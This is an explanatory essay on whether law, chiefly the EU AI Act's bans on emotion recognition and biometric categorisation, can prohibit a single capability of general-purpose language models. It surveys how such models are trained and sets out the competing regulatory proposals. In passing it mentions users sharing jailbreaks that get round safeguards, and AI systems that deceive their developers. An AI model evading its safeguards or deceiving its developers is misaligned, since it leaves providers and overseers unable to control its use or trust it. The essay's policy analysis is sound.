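# Can a law ban one capability of a general-purpose language model? Modular and emergent capabilities and what they mean for regulation

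## What the laws prohibit and how a language model acquires its capabilities

A general-purpose language model is a neural network that can write, translate, summarise, program and answer questions, and that companies build into many different products. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, now usually with images and sound as well, and most of its abilities come from that one process rather than from code written for each ability. Some laws prohibit particular things such software might do, such as working out from an employee's face whether the employee is unhappy.

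The authorities can enforce a prohibition like that by taking a product off the market if it does nothing else. It is less clear how a developer would comply when a model also does many lawful things. The developer might stop the product from delivering the capability, try to remove the capability from the model, or try to train a model that never acquires it. How much a law can reasonably demand depends partly on how far each of these is technically possible.

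### Two prohibitions in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists the practices that the EU bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. Eight have applied since February 2025. The ninth, added in 2026, covers software that generates sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Two of the older bans concern what a system infers about a person. The amending law, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of either.

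Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions in a workplace or an educational institution, except for medical or safety reasons. It forbids anyone to place such a system on the market, put it into service for this purpose, or use it, so it binds both sellers and users. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a *provider* as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. A *deployer* is anyone who uses a system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The same article defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, according to the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. That definition fits a product with one use better than a product with thousands, and how the bans apply to general-purpose models is a separate legal question.

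The reasons for the ban are in Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Lawmakers doubted the science because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does so differently at different times. They also considered the imbalance of power between employer and worker, or school and pupil.

The EU AI Act defines an *emotion recognition system* as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. *Biometric data* are personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of a face. Article 5(1)(f), which contains the ban, uses neither term and refers only to AI systems "to infer emotions". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) nonetheless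 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, for consistency with the rest of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* treats the definition of an emotion recognition system only as a reference point, because the ban is narrower.

The Commission interprets the ban as covering software that infers emotions from the rhythm of someone's typing but not from the content of written text, because only the rhythm is a behavioural characteristic. Faces, voices, posture and gait also count as biometric sources.

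The AI Act's definition of biometric data is also wider than the one in the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, which covers only data that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The Act's term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's, according to the European Commission's *Recital 14* page, but the Commission notes in its guidelines that the Act omits the identification requirement. The difference matters for recruiting software that reads a candidate's facial expressions in a video interview, which Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) considered in *EU law and emotion data*. The GDPR's special protection for biometric data does not apply, because the software does not use the face to identify the candidate, who has already given a name, but the AI Act still counts the expressions as biometric data.

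The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly. A system recognises emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only observes that the person is smiling. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so the ban does not cover a system that alerts a tired pilot. The Commission also interprets "workplace" broadly, to include job candidates during selection. A call centre may not track its staff's anger by voice, but Article 5(1)(f) does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The Commission interprets the medical and safety exception narrowly, so a system for detecting burnout among employees remains prohibited.

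Article 5(1)(g) prohibits biometric categorisation systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion or philosophical belief, politics, sexual orientation, sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union. The list is closed, so it does not cover sorting by eye colour. Labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired set of images is exempt, partly because developers need such labels to check whether their data under-represent some group. A feature is also exempt if it is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The Commission suggests that a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own bodies could qualify. A system that guesses users' politics from their photographs in order to target political messages is illegal. The Commission's examples of banned products also include one that "claims to be capable" of deducing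 a person's religion from their face, which implies that a system can be unlawful even if it does not work.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. About a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

### Training by prediction

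Developers train a language model in stages, and the first and largest is *pretraining*. Software cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. The quantity to minimise, the *loss*, for a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T is

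L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the network's *parameters*, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, and p is the probability that the network gives to the actual token xₜ after all the tokens before it. If the text runs "the cat sat on the mat" and the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and it falls to about 0.69 if training raises the probability to 0.5.

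Backpropagation calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and the training program makes these changes repeatedly across trillions of tokens. Nothing in the loss formula refers to translation, arithmetic or feelings. But a text often continues differently depending on whether a character is angry or relieved, so a network that distinguishes these cases will tend to have a lower loss. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, writes in an explainer that programmers specify how the network learns from data but not how it produces a result, so a new model's abilities are "discovered, not designed".

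*Post-training* turns the resulting text predictor into something people can use. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers. Then the model produces its own answers, which people, other models or automatic checks score, and developers train it to make the high-scoring kinds more likely. Post-training gives an assistant its manner and its tendency to refuse some requests. Developers also use it to train particular skills, most obviously in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Some capabilities of current models are therefore trained deliberately rather than being by-products of prediction. Models that accept pictures and sound convert them into numerical inputs that the network processes together with text, so one network can respond to a paragraph, a photograph or a recorded voice.

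### Models, systems and what people do with them

Training produces a *model*. Customers use an *AI system*, which contains a model along with other parts such as an interface, standing instructions that the user may never see, filters on inputs and outputs, logs, and monitoring. The AI Act makes the same distinction. Recital 97, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, describes models as essential components of AI systems that do not constitute systems on their own. Article 3 defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream products. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.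 The bans in Article 5 apply to systems.

The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is not clear-cut. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collected definitions from laws, standards and academic papers, and found 83 for "AI system" and related terms but only 43 for "AI model". Many of those 43 were derivative or tied to a subtype of model. For neural networks, the paper proposes defining a model as the trained parameters and the architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface.

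Two cases show why it matters whether a law targets a model or the system built around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an app that produced obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because components of their own system had elicited the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, and OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. The disclosures changed the system but not the model's parameters, which the personal data may already have affected.

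A model's capabilities also differ from its tendencies and its uses. A *capability* is the ability to perform a type of task when suitably prompted or further trained, even if nobody ever asks for it. A *tendency* is how readily the model performs the task in ordinary operation. *Use* is an act by a person or an organisation. A model that developers have trained to decline questions about people's moods has a weak tendency to answer them but may have the full capability. Another model might answer such questions readily but be part of a product whose customers ask only for tax advice. It has both the capability and the tendency, but nobody uses them.

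The words "or further trained" need a limit, because almost any network can acquire almost any skill with enough new training. The informative case is a capability that returns after far less training than it would take to teach it from scratch.

A model's capabilities are harder to establish than its uses. CSET observes that tests can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, because the tester may have missed the prompt that would reveal it. A model can also turn out to be more capable than its developers thought. For example, asking models to reason step by step made them much better at mathematical problems without further training.

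### What "modular" and "emergent" mean

In software engineering, a program is *modular* if an engineer can change each part separately, with predictable effects on the whole. Cars are modular too, because a mechanic can replace a failed part with an identical one. A language model's capability is modular if it depends on an identifiable part of the network and someone could remove it with little effect on the rest. Modularity is a matter of degree, since removing a capability might leave the others intact, slightly worsen performance on related tasks, or make the model useless.

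"Emergent" is a more troublesome word, because people use it for at least three different things.

"Emergent" often means that nobody trained for the capability separately. If a model trained only to predict text can judge the mood of a letter, that capability is emergent in this sense. The ability to tell angry recordings from calm ones is not emergent if developers trained the model on thousands of recordings labelled "angry" and "calm", even though no engineer chose the parameters that distinguish them.

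Machine-learning researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by a team mainly at Google, popularized this usage. It defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. CSET notes that the idea also includes suddenness and unpredictability, which the definition omits. The standard example is three-digit addition, at which models did badly up to a certain size and then quickly did well. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or result from how they measure performance.

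The oldest sense of "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems, where an emergent property belongs to a whole and is hard to predict from its parts. Ant colony behaviour and market prices are examples. In CSET's account, people design a neural network's structure and training algorithm, and every ability the network attains is emergent in this sense.

For prohibitions, it matters most whether anyone set out to train the capability, because only then was there a separate step that the developer could have skipped. The term "emergent" is best kept for capabilities that nobody set out to train, and "abruptly emergent" for capabilities that improve suddenly as models get larger.

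A capability could be both emergent and modular, because whether anyone trained for it doesn't determine whether it sits in a separable part of the network. Nobody designed the human kidney, yet surgeons can remove one without much harm to the donor. Conversely, a developer might deliberately train a model for a skill and find that the skill has spread through the entire network. A capability's abrupt appearance doesn't show where it is located either. Only the complex-systems sense of "emergent" is in tension with modularity, and even there CSET says that predicting the whole from the parts is very difficult, not that it is impossible. Whether an engineer could remove a model's ability to infer emotions therefore has to be settled by evidence about actual networks, not by the fact that no engineer programmed it.

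### An employer's request

Suppose a company in the EU subscribes to a general-purpose assistant built on a model that accepts text, sound and video. The provider sells it for drafting, summarising, translation and analysis. The instructions and advertising do not mention emotions, and no one trained the model separately to recognise them.

A manager at the company uploads a video recording of an interview with a job candidate, which contains the candidate's face, voice and words. The manager also uploads a folder of chat messages between staff, in plain text with names and times but no record of how people typed them. The manager then asks the assistant how each person feels.

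## Three views on banning a single capability

Lawmakers who want the manager's request to fail have three options. They could require the provider to sell an assistant that cannot read emotions. They could instead regulate how the manager uses the assistant or how the provider manages its risks. Or they could allow the capability but require safeguards that stop the assistant from reading emotions for employers.

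All three views have serious advocates, but none was writing about quite this case. Campaigners against emotion recognition mostly had purpose-built products in mind. The arguments for removable capabilities and for safeguards come from work on dangerous scientific knowledge and on sexual deepfakes.

### Keeping the capability out of products

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, did not ban emotion recognition. Two months later, two data protection bodies asked for a ban: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), they called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted the law to prohibit it, except in well-specified cases in health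 care and research. They also wanted to ban systems that use biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, politics, sexual orientation or any other ground on which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination.

EDPB and EDPS warned that the draft's prohibitions had so many qualifications that they could turn out to be meaningless in practice. Discussing cameras that identify people in public places, they added that a system's intrusiveness does not necessarily depend on its purpose, because a private security firm's cameras threaten privacy as much as a police force's do. If the same is true of emotion recognition, a ban limited to certain uses misses part of the harm.

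Campaign groups took up the demand. In May 2022, Access Now, the digital rights network EDRi and the European Disability Forum led the drafting of a "comprehensive prohibition", according to Access Now's *The EU AI Act proposal*. The summary in EDRi's *The EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* mentions one limited exemption, which covers assistive technologies for people with disabilities.

Marda and Jakubowska, writing for the campaign group ARTICLE 19 and for EDRi, first attack the science. Commercial systems that analyse faces mostly rely on the psychologist Paul Ekman's Basic Emotion Theory, which holds that inner emotions show on the face in much the same way in every culture. A 2019 expert review of more than a thousand papers found no reliable relationship between facial expressions and inner states. Marda and Jakubowska therefore reject training the systems until they become accurate,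 because they think the systems can never do what their makers claim. They also argue that the software violates people's dignity by putting them into arbitrary categories that concern the most intimate parts of their lives. Nor can people disprove the result, since an applicant whom the software labels nervous, for example, has no way to show that they were calm.

The EU's eventual ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, which some campaigners consider too little. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), which the Washington research centre sent to the Dutch data protection authority, call for a ban in all contexts. EPIC argues that emotion recognition does harm whether or not it works. ProPublica journalists examined an "aggression detector" for schools in 2019 and found that cheering, loud laughter and coughing could set it off. Even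 an accurate detector would have made students more guarded. In a survey EPIC cites, 58% of students said monitoring had led them to hold back their honest thoughts, but the survey was about school monitoring in general, so it is only indirect evidence about emotion recognition.

In its answer to a Commission consultation, Access Now asked why the ban leaves out policing and migration, where the imbalance of power is greatest. It also wanted the safety exception limited to detecting fatigue, which the Act does not count as an emotion. In *Amendments to the AI Acts treatment of biometric categorisation* (2022), Access Now also warned that even sorting people by hair colour could serve as a proxy for racial profiling. This is an argument against short, closed lists of forbidden inferences, since a permitted capability can stand in for a prohibited one.

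The scientific and moral objections have different consequences for a general-purpose model. If nobody can infer emotions from faces, there is no capability to remove, and the law only has to stop companies from selling products with false claims. The moral objection, which is based on dignity, applies to software that works, and probably more strongly the better it works. The review of a thousand papers also concerned faces, whereas people often say in writing how they feel. EPIC counts text analysis as emotion recognition, while the Commission interprets the current ban as excluding it. A ban as broad as EPIC's would cover the manager's folder of chat messages as well as the video, and it would be much harder to make a language model comply with it.

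The vendor of a purpose-built product can easily comply with a ban by no longer selling it. EPIC describes such a product as software that extracts features, such as the position of the eyebrows, and compares them with examples that people have labelled with emotions. The provider of a general-purpose assistant needs a way to remove one capability and leave the rest.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) make the technical case for restricting a single capability. They are concerned about knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. Developers now train models to refuse dangerous requests and run *classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block such requests. Both are "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has", so users can find ways around them, and developers have to retune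 them for every release. Developers also restrict their strongest models to vetted customers, but then a customer gets either every capability or a model that is weaker at everything. Roland and colleagues would prefer to control access to each capability separately, so that a vetted biosecurity laboratory gets advanced virology and everyone else gets the same model without it. They have built experimental models with detachable parts, the largest with 5 billion parameters, but nobody has yet used the method in a production model.

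If this worked for emotions, an authority would not need to watch thousands of employers, and a manager could not get a useful answer by rephrasing the request.

### Too many uses to list

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. No single statute governs knives. Some governments restrict switchblades, airlines keep blades out of the cabin, hospitals count scalpels after an operation, and criminal law covers stabbings. The rules vary by setting because the harm depends on how someone uses the knife. General-purpose models have far more uses than any knife, and users keep finding new uses that the developers did not foresee.

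Coglianese and Crum, a law professor and a computer scientist, conclude that prescriptive regulation, which dictates how a firm must design its product or how people may use it, will fail. To write such rules, a regulator would have to predict how a model will be used and what problems each use will cause, but even developers are often surprised by what their models can do. Standards for measured performance have a similar weakness. A restaurant might use a model to take orders, which seems harmless, and later let it answer questions about life-threatening allergies. A standard for taking orders would not protect customers from wrong answers about allergies. Liability doesn't require such foresight, but it applies only after someone has been harmed, and that person may struggle to prove what caused the damage.

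They prefer *management-based regulation*. The law would require a firm to identify its product's risks, write and carry out a plan to control them, and revise the plan as problems appear, while government or independent auditors check the work. The assistant's provider would have to consider that employers might ask the assistant about their staff's feelings, decide what to do about that, and show an auditor that it had done both.

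The argument is more persuasive against design rules than against bans on conduct. A law that forbids employers to infer their staff's emotions doesn't require anyone to list the model's other uses. Knives, the argument's analogy, are also subject to some outright bans, such as the one on blades in aircraft cabins. A duty to manage risks also leaves much to the firm's judgment, and Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms' efforts may slacken if regulators stop paying attention.

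Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also doubt that lawmakers can regulate advanced AI through lists of uses, but they propose a different remedy. They argue that rules on uses can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, because compliance costs discourage companies from adopting AI at all. They illustrate a separate problem with rules on models using SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its strength to reinforcement learning and to the time it spent reasoning before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

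If a system's abilities depend partly on how long it is allowed to reason and what software surrounds the model, an authority that enforces a capability ban by testing the model alone could miss a capability that customers will have. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered whether a law could instead refer directly to dangerous properties of models, but thought it was too early because experts still disagree about what those properties are and how to measure them.

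Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the companies that develop the most powerful systems, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Annual spending on AI research or computing power might determine which companies the law covers. Their proposal addresses which firms a law on advanced AI should cover but leaves the firms' duties open. Coglianese and Crum propose what a regulated firm should have to do, so a legislature could adopt either proposal alone or combine them.

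Neither would settle the manager's request. Ball and Ramakrishnan address risks such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that deceive their developers, and they expressly leave aside narrow software such as facial recognition. A statute of the kind they propose would not apply to the employer or to a small company selling an emotion scanner.

### Requiring safeguards instead

The human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch took a third position in April 2026, when the EU was considering its ban on sexual deepfakes made without consent. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, supported the ban but wanted it to apply only to systems that lack reasonable safeguards. Generating nude images can be lawful, since the person shown may be fictional or may have consented. No provider can guarantee that its safeguards will hold, because users share ways around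 them in online forums. A provider liable for every successful evasion, or *jailbreak*, could comply only by withdrawing the product.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would instead make providers and deployers liable if they fail to install adequate safeguards and do not act when misuse occurs. Safeguards should be as strict as possible, and companies should keep testing them and give users a way to report weaknesses. If another developer builds on a model and strips out its protections, liability should pass to that developer. They are especially concerned about open-source models, whose original developers cannot control what others do with them.

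For the assistant, this would mean that the provider trains it to decline the manager's question about the video and regularly checks that it still does. The provider would not be breaking the law merely because an employer who kept trying could get an answer.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "reasonable". Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would not ban a system whose safeguards people can bypass only "with considerable effort", but the effort needed falls quickly once someone posts a working method online. They accept that even a temporary bypass can seriously harm victims.

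Emotion recognition is also harder to filter than sexual deepfakes, because a filter can often detect that an image is sexual but cannot determine from a video whether the person asking is the speaker's employer. Asking for consent, which the brief recommends for pictures of real people, would also help less. EPIC argues that pupils cannot freely consent to their school's monitoring, and the same imbalance of power exists between a job candidate and an employer.

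### Authors who combine these views

Few of these authors hold one view for every product. AlgorithmWatch supported the 2022 paper against biometric categorisation and signed an appeal to members of the European Parliament, published by ARTICLE 19 (2023), demanding a ban on emotion recognition. The positions are compatible if a purpose-built emotion scanner has no lawful use worth protecting and an image generator has many. Even the 2026 brief asks developers to prevent sexual deepfakes in the underlying model as well as by checking what users type, which is close to asking them to keep the capability out of the model.

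Roland and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities available to vetted users, so their proposal resembles a licence more than a ban. Coglianese and Crum accept performance standards where a company has turned a general model into a tool for one task. They also expect stricter scrutiny for more capable models, just as some laws treat long knives differently from short ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some rules on models and uses but give them a secondary role.

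The data protection bodies proposed a broad ban but also argued for assessing uses. They acknowledged that a provider cannot always foresee every use of its system, so they wanted the organisation using it to carry out its own assessment. Their exception for health care also creates a technical problem for general-purpose models that matters little for purpose-built products. If a hospital may use a general-purpose model to recognise a patient's distress, the developer cannot simply delete that capability from the only model it sells. It would need a second model, a detachable part, or safeguards that distinguish hospital use from office use.

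### The points on which they part

Much of the disagreement concerns five questions, the first of which is what the law forbids. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes prohibitions on a system's capabilities, on particular uses of it, and on harmful outcomes. A capability prohibition would keep the assistant off the market if it could infer emotions at all, and authorities would have to evaluate it before release. Only this kind of prohibition requires the developer to change the model. A use prohibition would forbid the manager to ask the assistant about a candidate's emotions, and authorities would have to investigate employers. Under an outcome prohibition, the employer might be liable if a candidate lost the job because of the assistant's answer. Enforcing this prohibition would require incident reports and someone able to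 bring a claim.

How the model acquired the capability also matters, because a developer can leave out a separate training step only if there was one. CFG's *Unexpected capabilities*, an article from a European think tank, notes that some abilities, such as answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly as models became larger. A developer might therefore comply with a ban this year and unintentionally break it with next year's model. Access Now holds that the technical method should not decide whether the law applies, because a developer could rebuild a neural network as a set of rules with the same effects. That seems right about the harm, since the person being assessed is no better off if the capability arose by accident, but how it arose still affects what the developer can do about it.

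The capability may also be inseparable from others. Roland and colleagues concede that virology may be so closely related to general biology that no method can remove one and spare the other. Reading emotions could be similar, since a model has to keep track of what the characters feel to follow the plot of a novel. If the two abilities depend on the same parts of the network, a law that requires removing one in effect bans the general-purpose model.

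Even a successful removal might not last, and it might be impossible to prove. A little further training could restore the capability, and, as CSET observed, tests cannot generally show that a capability is absent. If a model passed a hundred tests randomly sampled from ordinary requests, its failure rate on such requests could still plausibly be almost 3%, and people trying to evade a ban do not choose their requests at random. CFG concludes that governments should not rely on capability tests alone. Safeguards have the same problem, because no tester can try every jailbreak. Whether it requires removal or safeguards, a workable law would probably have to specify how much effort a model must withstand.

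Finally, the bans differ in how much else is lost. Banning emotion scanners loses very little if EPIC is right that they do not work. But a general-purpose assistant that could not recognise emotions at all might translate a furious letter of complaint as a polite enquiry, or fail to notice that a user is in distress.

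## What EU law asks of a general-purpose model that can infer emotions

EU law does not require providers to make their assistants unable to recognise emotions. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, classes it as high-risk elsewhere, and requires organisations that use it to inform the people exposed to it. If lawmakers had banned the capability itself, the last two rules would have little to apply to. But a provider can break the law by selling a system that infers emotions, and whether a general-purpose assistant counts as one depends on the wording of Article 5.

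### The wording of the two bans

The phrase "for this specific purpose" in Article 5(1)(f) qualifies only one of the three forbidden acts, putting a system into service, which means supplying it for its first use. A firm that installs an assistant to draft letters therefore does not breach that part of the ban, even if the assistant could also judge employees' moods. But the phrase does not qualify "use", so if the firm later asks the assistant to judge from a video how an employee feels, the firm's original reason for buying the assistant does not matter.

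Placing on the market is the difficult case, because "to infer emotions" could describe what a system is for or what it can do. In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission seems to favour the second reading, since it extends the phrase to technology that is "capable of inferring emotions" when it goes on the market. Taken literally, that could make it illegal to sell almost any assistant that accepts video for use in offices. The footnote may only mean that a product nobody has used yet has not inferred anything, so an authority has to ask what it could do. The ban on untargeted scraping of faces has the same three-part wording, and the Commission concludes that it covers only tools for untargeted scraping, not every tool that someone could use to build a face database. By analogy, Article 5(1)(f) would cover systems meant for inferring emotions at work, and a general-purpose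 assistant would not qualify just because it can do so.

The workplace and education limits depend on how the software is used as well as where. According to the European Commission, a call centre worker may train with software that infers emotions from the voice, provided that the results never reach the personnel department or affect the worker's job. Someone learning a language privately may use an app that recognises emotions, but a school may not require its pupils to use it. The Commission also considers stadium cameras used to detect aggressive visitors to be outside the ban, even though they inevitably film security staff, because the staff are not the target. The operator must still take precautions. In each case the software has the same capability whether its use is legal or not, so a developer who removed the capability would prevent the legal uses as well as the banned ones.

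The medical and safety exceptions also depend on why someone uses the system. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. It also accepts systems that assist autistic employees or make a workplace more accessible to blind or deaf people. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot rely on this exception to prevent theft. Even a permitted use must be strictly necessary, and the employer should first consider less intrusive alternatives. An employer may measure the boredom of someone operating a dangerous machine if a lapse in concentration would put people at risk, but not the boredom of office workers. The employer may not use those measurements to assess the operator's performance.

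Article 5(1)(g), the ban on biometric categorisation, covers the same three acts but has no workplace limit and no medical exception. The European Commission interprets it as covering only systems whose objective is to infer one of the listed traits. The system must also categorise people individually, so the ban does not cover an estimate for a whole group. And it must rely on the body, so the ban covers guessing someone's religion from their face but not from a headscarf or a cross. On this interpretation, a provider may sell an assistant that happens to be able to guess a stranger's religion from a photograph of their face, but a shop may not use it to sort its customers by religion.

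### What the Commission expects of providers and deployers

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025, and paragraphs 39 to 41 of that version deal with general-purpose systems. The guidelines have been available in all the EU's official languages since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. The official text is on the Commission's page *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), which repeats that the guidelines are not binding.

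Paragraph 39 confirms that the bans apply to these systems and that each company should take the measures it is best placed to take. Under paragraph 40, providers should not sell a system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. The European Commission expects "effective and verifiable" safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. Its example is a chatbot that might manipulate people and significantly harm them. The provider can address this in the chatbot's design before release, because harmful manipulation is wrong in any setting.

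Paragraph 41 concerns bans that depend on a very specific purpose, and a footnote lists the bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation among them. The Commission accepts that the provider of a general-purpose system able to infer emotions may not know where a customer will use it, or whether the medical or safety exception applies. Such a provider may have to rely mainly on the following measures:

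- terms of use that exclude the prohibited use
- instructions that tell customers how they may use the system and what human oversight it needs
- action against a customer once the provider learns of misuse, whether from a report or from its own checks
- monitoring for misuse where appropriate, without general surveillance of what customers do

Deployers must not use any system in a prohibited way. The Commission also expects them not to bypass the provider's built-in safeguards.

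None of these measures removes the capability from the model. The approach resembles the one AlgorithmWatch later proposed for sexual deepfakes. The Commission is also rather vague about what it requires. Paragraph 40 says providers are "expected" to exclude prohibited practices in their contracts, but paragraph 41 says they "may" do so for emotion recognition.

A provider's ability to prevent misuse also depends on how it supplies the system. A provider that runs an assistant on its own servers can check for misuse, but one that lets customers download the model usually cannot. Article 5 still applies to systems released under a free and open-source licence, so the developer of a downloadable system would have to rely more on licence terms, instructions and any safeguards it can build in before release.

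### Why written text falls outside the ban

The Commission excludes written text to keep the ban consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. If the ban covered text, software that judges mood from written messages would be illegal in an office but would not count as emotion recognition anywhere else. But the ban does not use the Act's defined term, "emotion recognition system", so the Court of Justice could decide that it covers text.

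The European Commission illustrates the exclusion with a harmless example, software that analyses the tone of an article. But the exclusion covers any inference that does not rely on biometric data, including one about a named employee. An employer could therefore analyse a team's chat messages to prevent conflict without breaching Article 5, even though the Commission would prohibit software that monitors the emotional tone of the team's video calls for the same purpose.

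Language models make it easy to move from biometric data to text. An assistant could transcribe a recorded interview and then judge the speaker's mood from the transcript alone. That inference would probably fall outside the Commission's interpretation because it would rely on words, even though the recording contains biometric data.

The line is even less clear when one network processes a person's face, voice and words together. If the assistant says that a candidate seemed nervous, the answer alone does not show whether the assistant relied on the candidate's voice or on a remark about being nervous. An authority could submit only the transcript and compare the two answers. If they differed, the face or voice probably affected the first answer, but identical answers would not prove that neither did.

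### Whether the source of the data should matter

*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) argues that the source of an inference about someone's mental state should not decide whether the law applies. Suppose an employer receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score might come from a wearable device that reads brain signals, or from software that analyzes the applicant's writing and old posts. If the score, its accuracy and the employer's decision are the same, the applicant is in the same position either way. A rule that covers only one source also lets employers avoid it by switching to another.

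Such scores can do harm even when they are inaccurate. In one study that Horiuchi cites, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from up to 200 of each person's Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own reports, so they accounted for only about 8% of the variation between people. Newer models may do better, but an employer could have relied on those estimates anyway. More accurate estimates could also do harm, by revealing things to an employer that an applicant wanted to keep private.

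Horiuchi proposes a rule with three conditions. Technology must produce or substantially shape a score, label or other output. Someone must present or treat that output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels or is disposed. And the output must relate to an identifiable person. Predicting the next token does not by itself meet these conditions. Horiuchi writes that "general technical capability is insufficient", so even this broader rule would not ban the capability itself.

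The proposal would use seven yes-or-no questions to assign each practice to one of three levels of duties or to a category of presumptively prohibited practices, rather than simply extend the EU's ban to text. Any use in a major employment decision would carry the highest level of duties or be presumptively prohibited. The employer would have to validate the method for that use, disclose its role, and let the applicant contest the result before a person with authority to overrule it. A case like this would be presumptively prohibited only if the inference was secret or practically impossible to refuse, concerned a core attribute such as mental health or political commitment (not a passing mood), and was used for a major decision or for manipulation.

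Horiuchi also gives reasons for keeping rules based on the source. Regulators can recognise a brain scanner more easily than decide which outputs amount to claims about a mind. Recording brain activity can also be invasive and hard to avoid. Faces and voices raise a similar problem, since an employee has less control over an expression than over what they write. A broad legal category of "mental data" might also give doubtful guesses the status of facts, so Horiuchi's rule treats an output as a claim that still needs justification.

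The breadth of the three conditions is a more serious problem for language models than Horiuchi's examples suggest. If an assistant summarises an email thread and notes that a colleague is annoyed about a deadline, it has stated how an identifiable person feels. That seems to meet all three conditions, so at least the lowest level of duties, such as notice and a way to delete the result, would apply to much ordinary office work. A ban that ignored the source of the data would be much worse, because the provider might have to stop the assistant from summarising emails properly. Horiuchi describes the thresholds as provisional and has not tested them.

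In its first annual review of the list of bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission saw no immediate need to widen the ban on emotion recognition, despite numerous requests to extend it, particularly to migration. The Commission's reason was that it had no evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people. However, those rules did not yet apply, so there was little experience that could have provided such evidence. Changing the bans in Article 5 requires new legislation, whereas the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list itself.

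### When permitted emotion recognition is high-risk

Emotion recognition from biometric data that the ban doesn't cover usually counts as high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. This includes systems that analyse the voices of a call centre's customers, and systems that qualify for the medical or safety exception. The draft high-risk guidelines would also include smartwatch software that infers feelings from heart rate, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Horiuchi reports that an amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

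The duty to inform people began to apply on 2 August 2026. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, as a European Commission page on transparency explains. Informing people does not make a prohibited use lawful, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out about the workplace ban.

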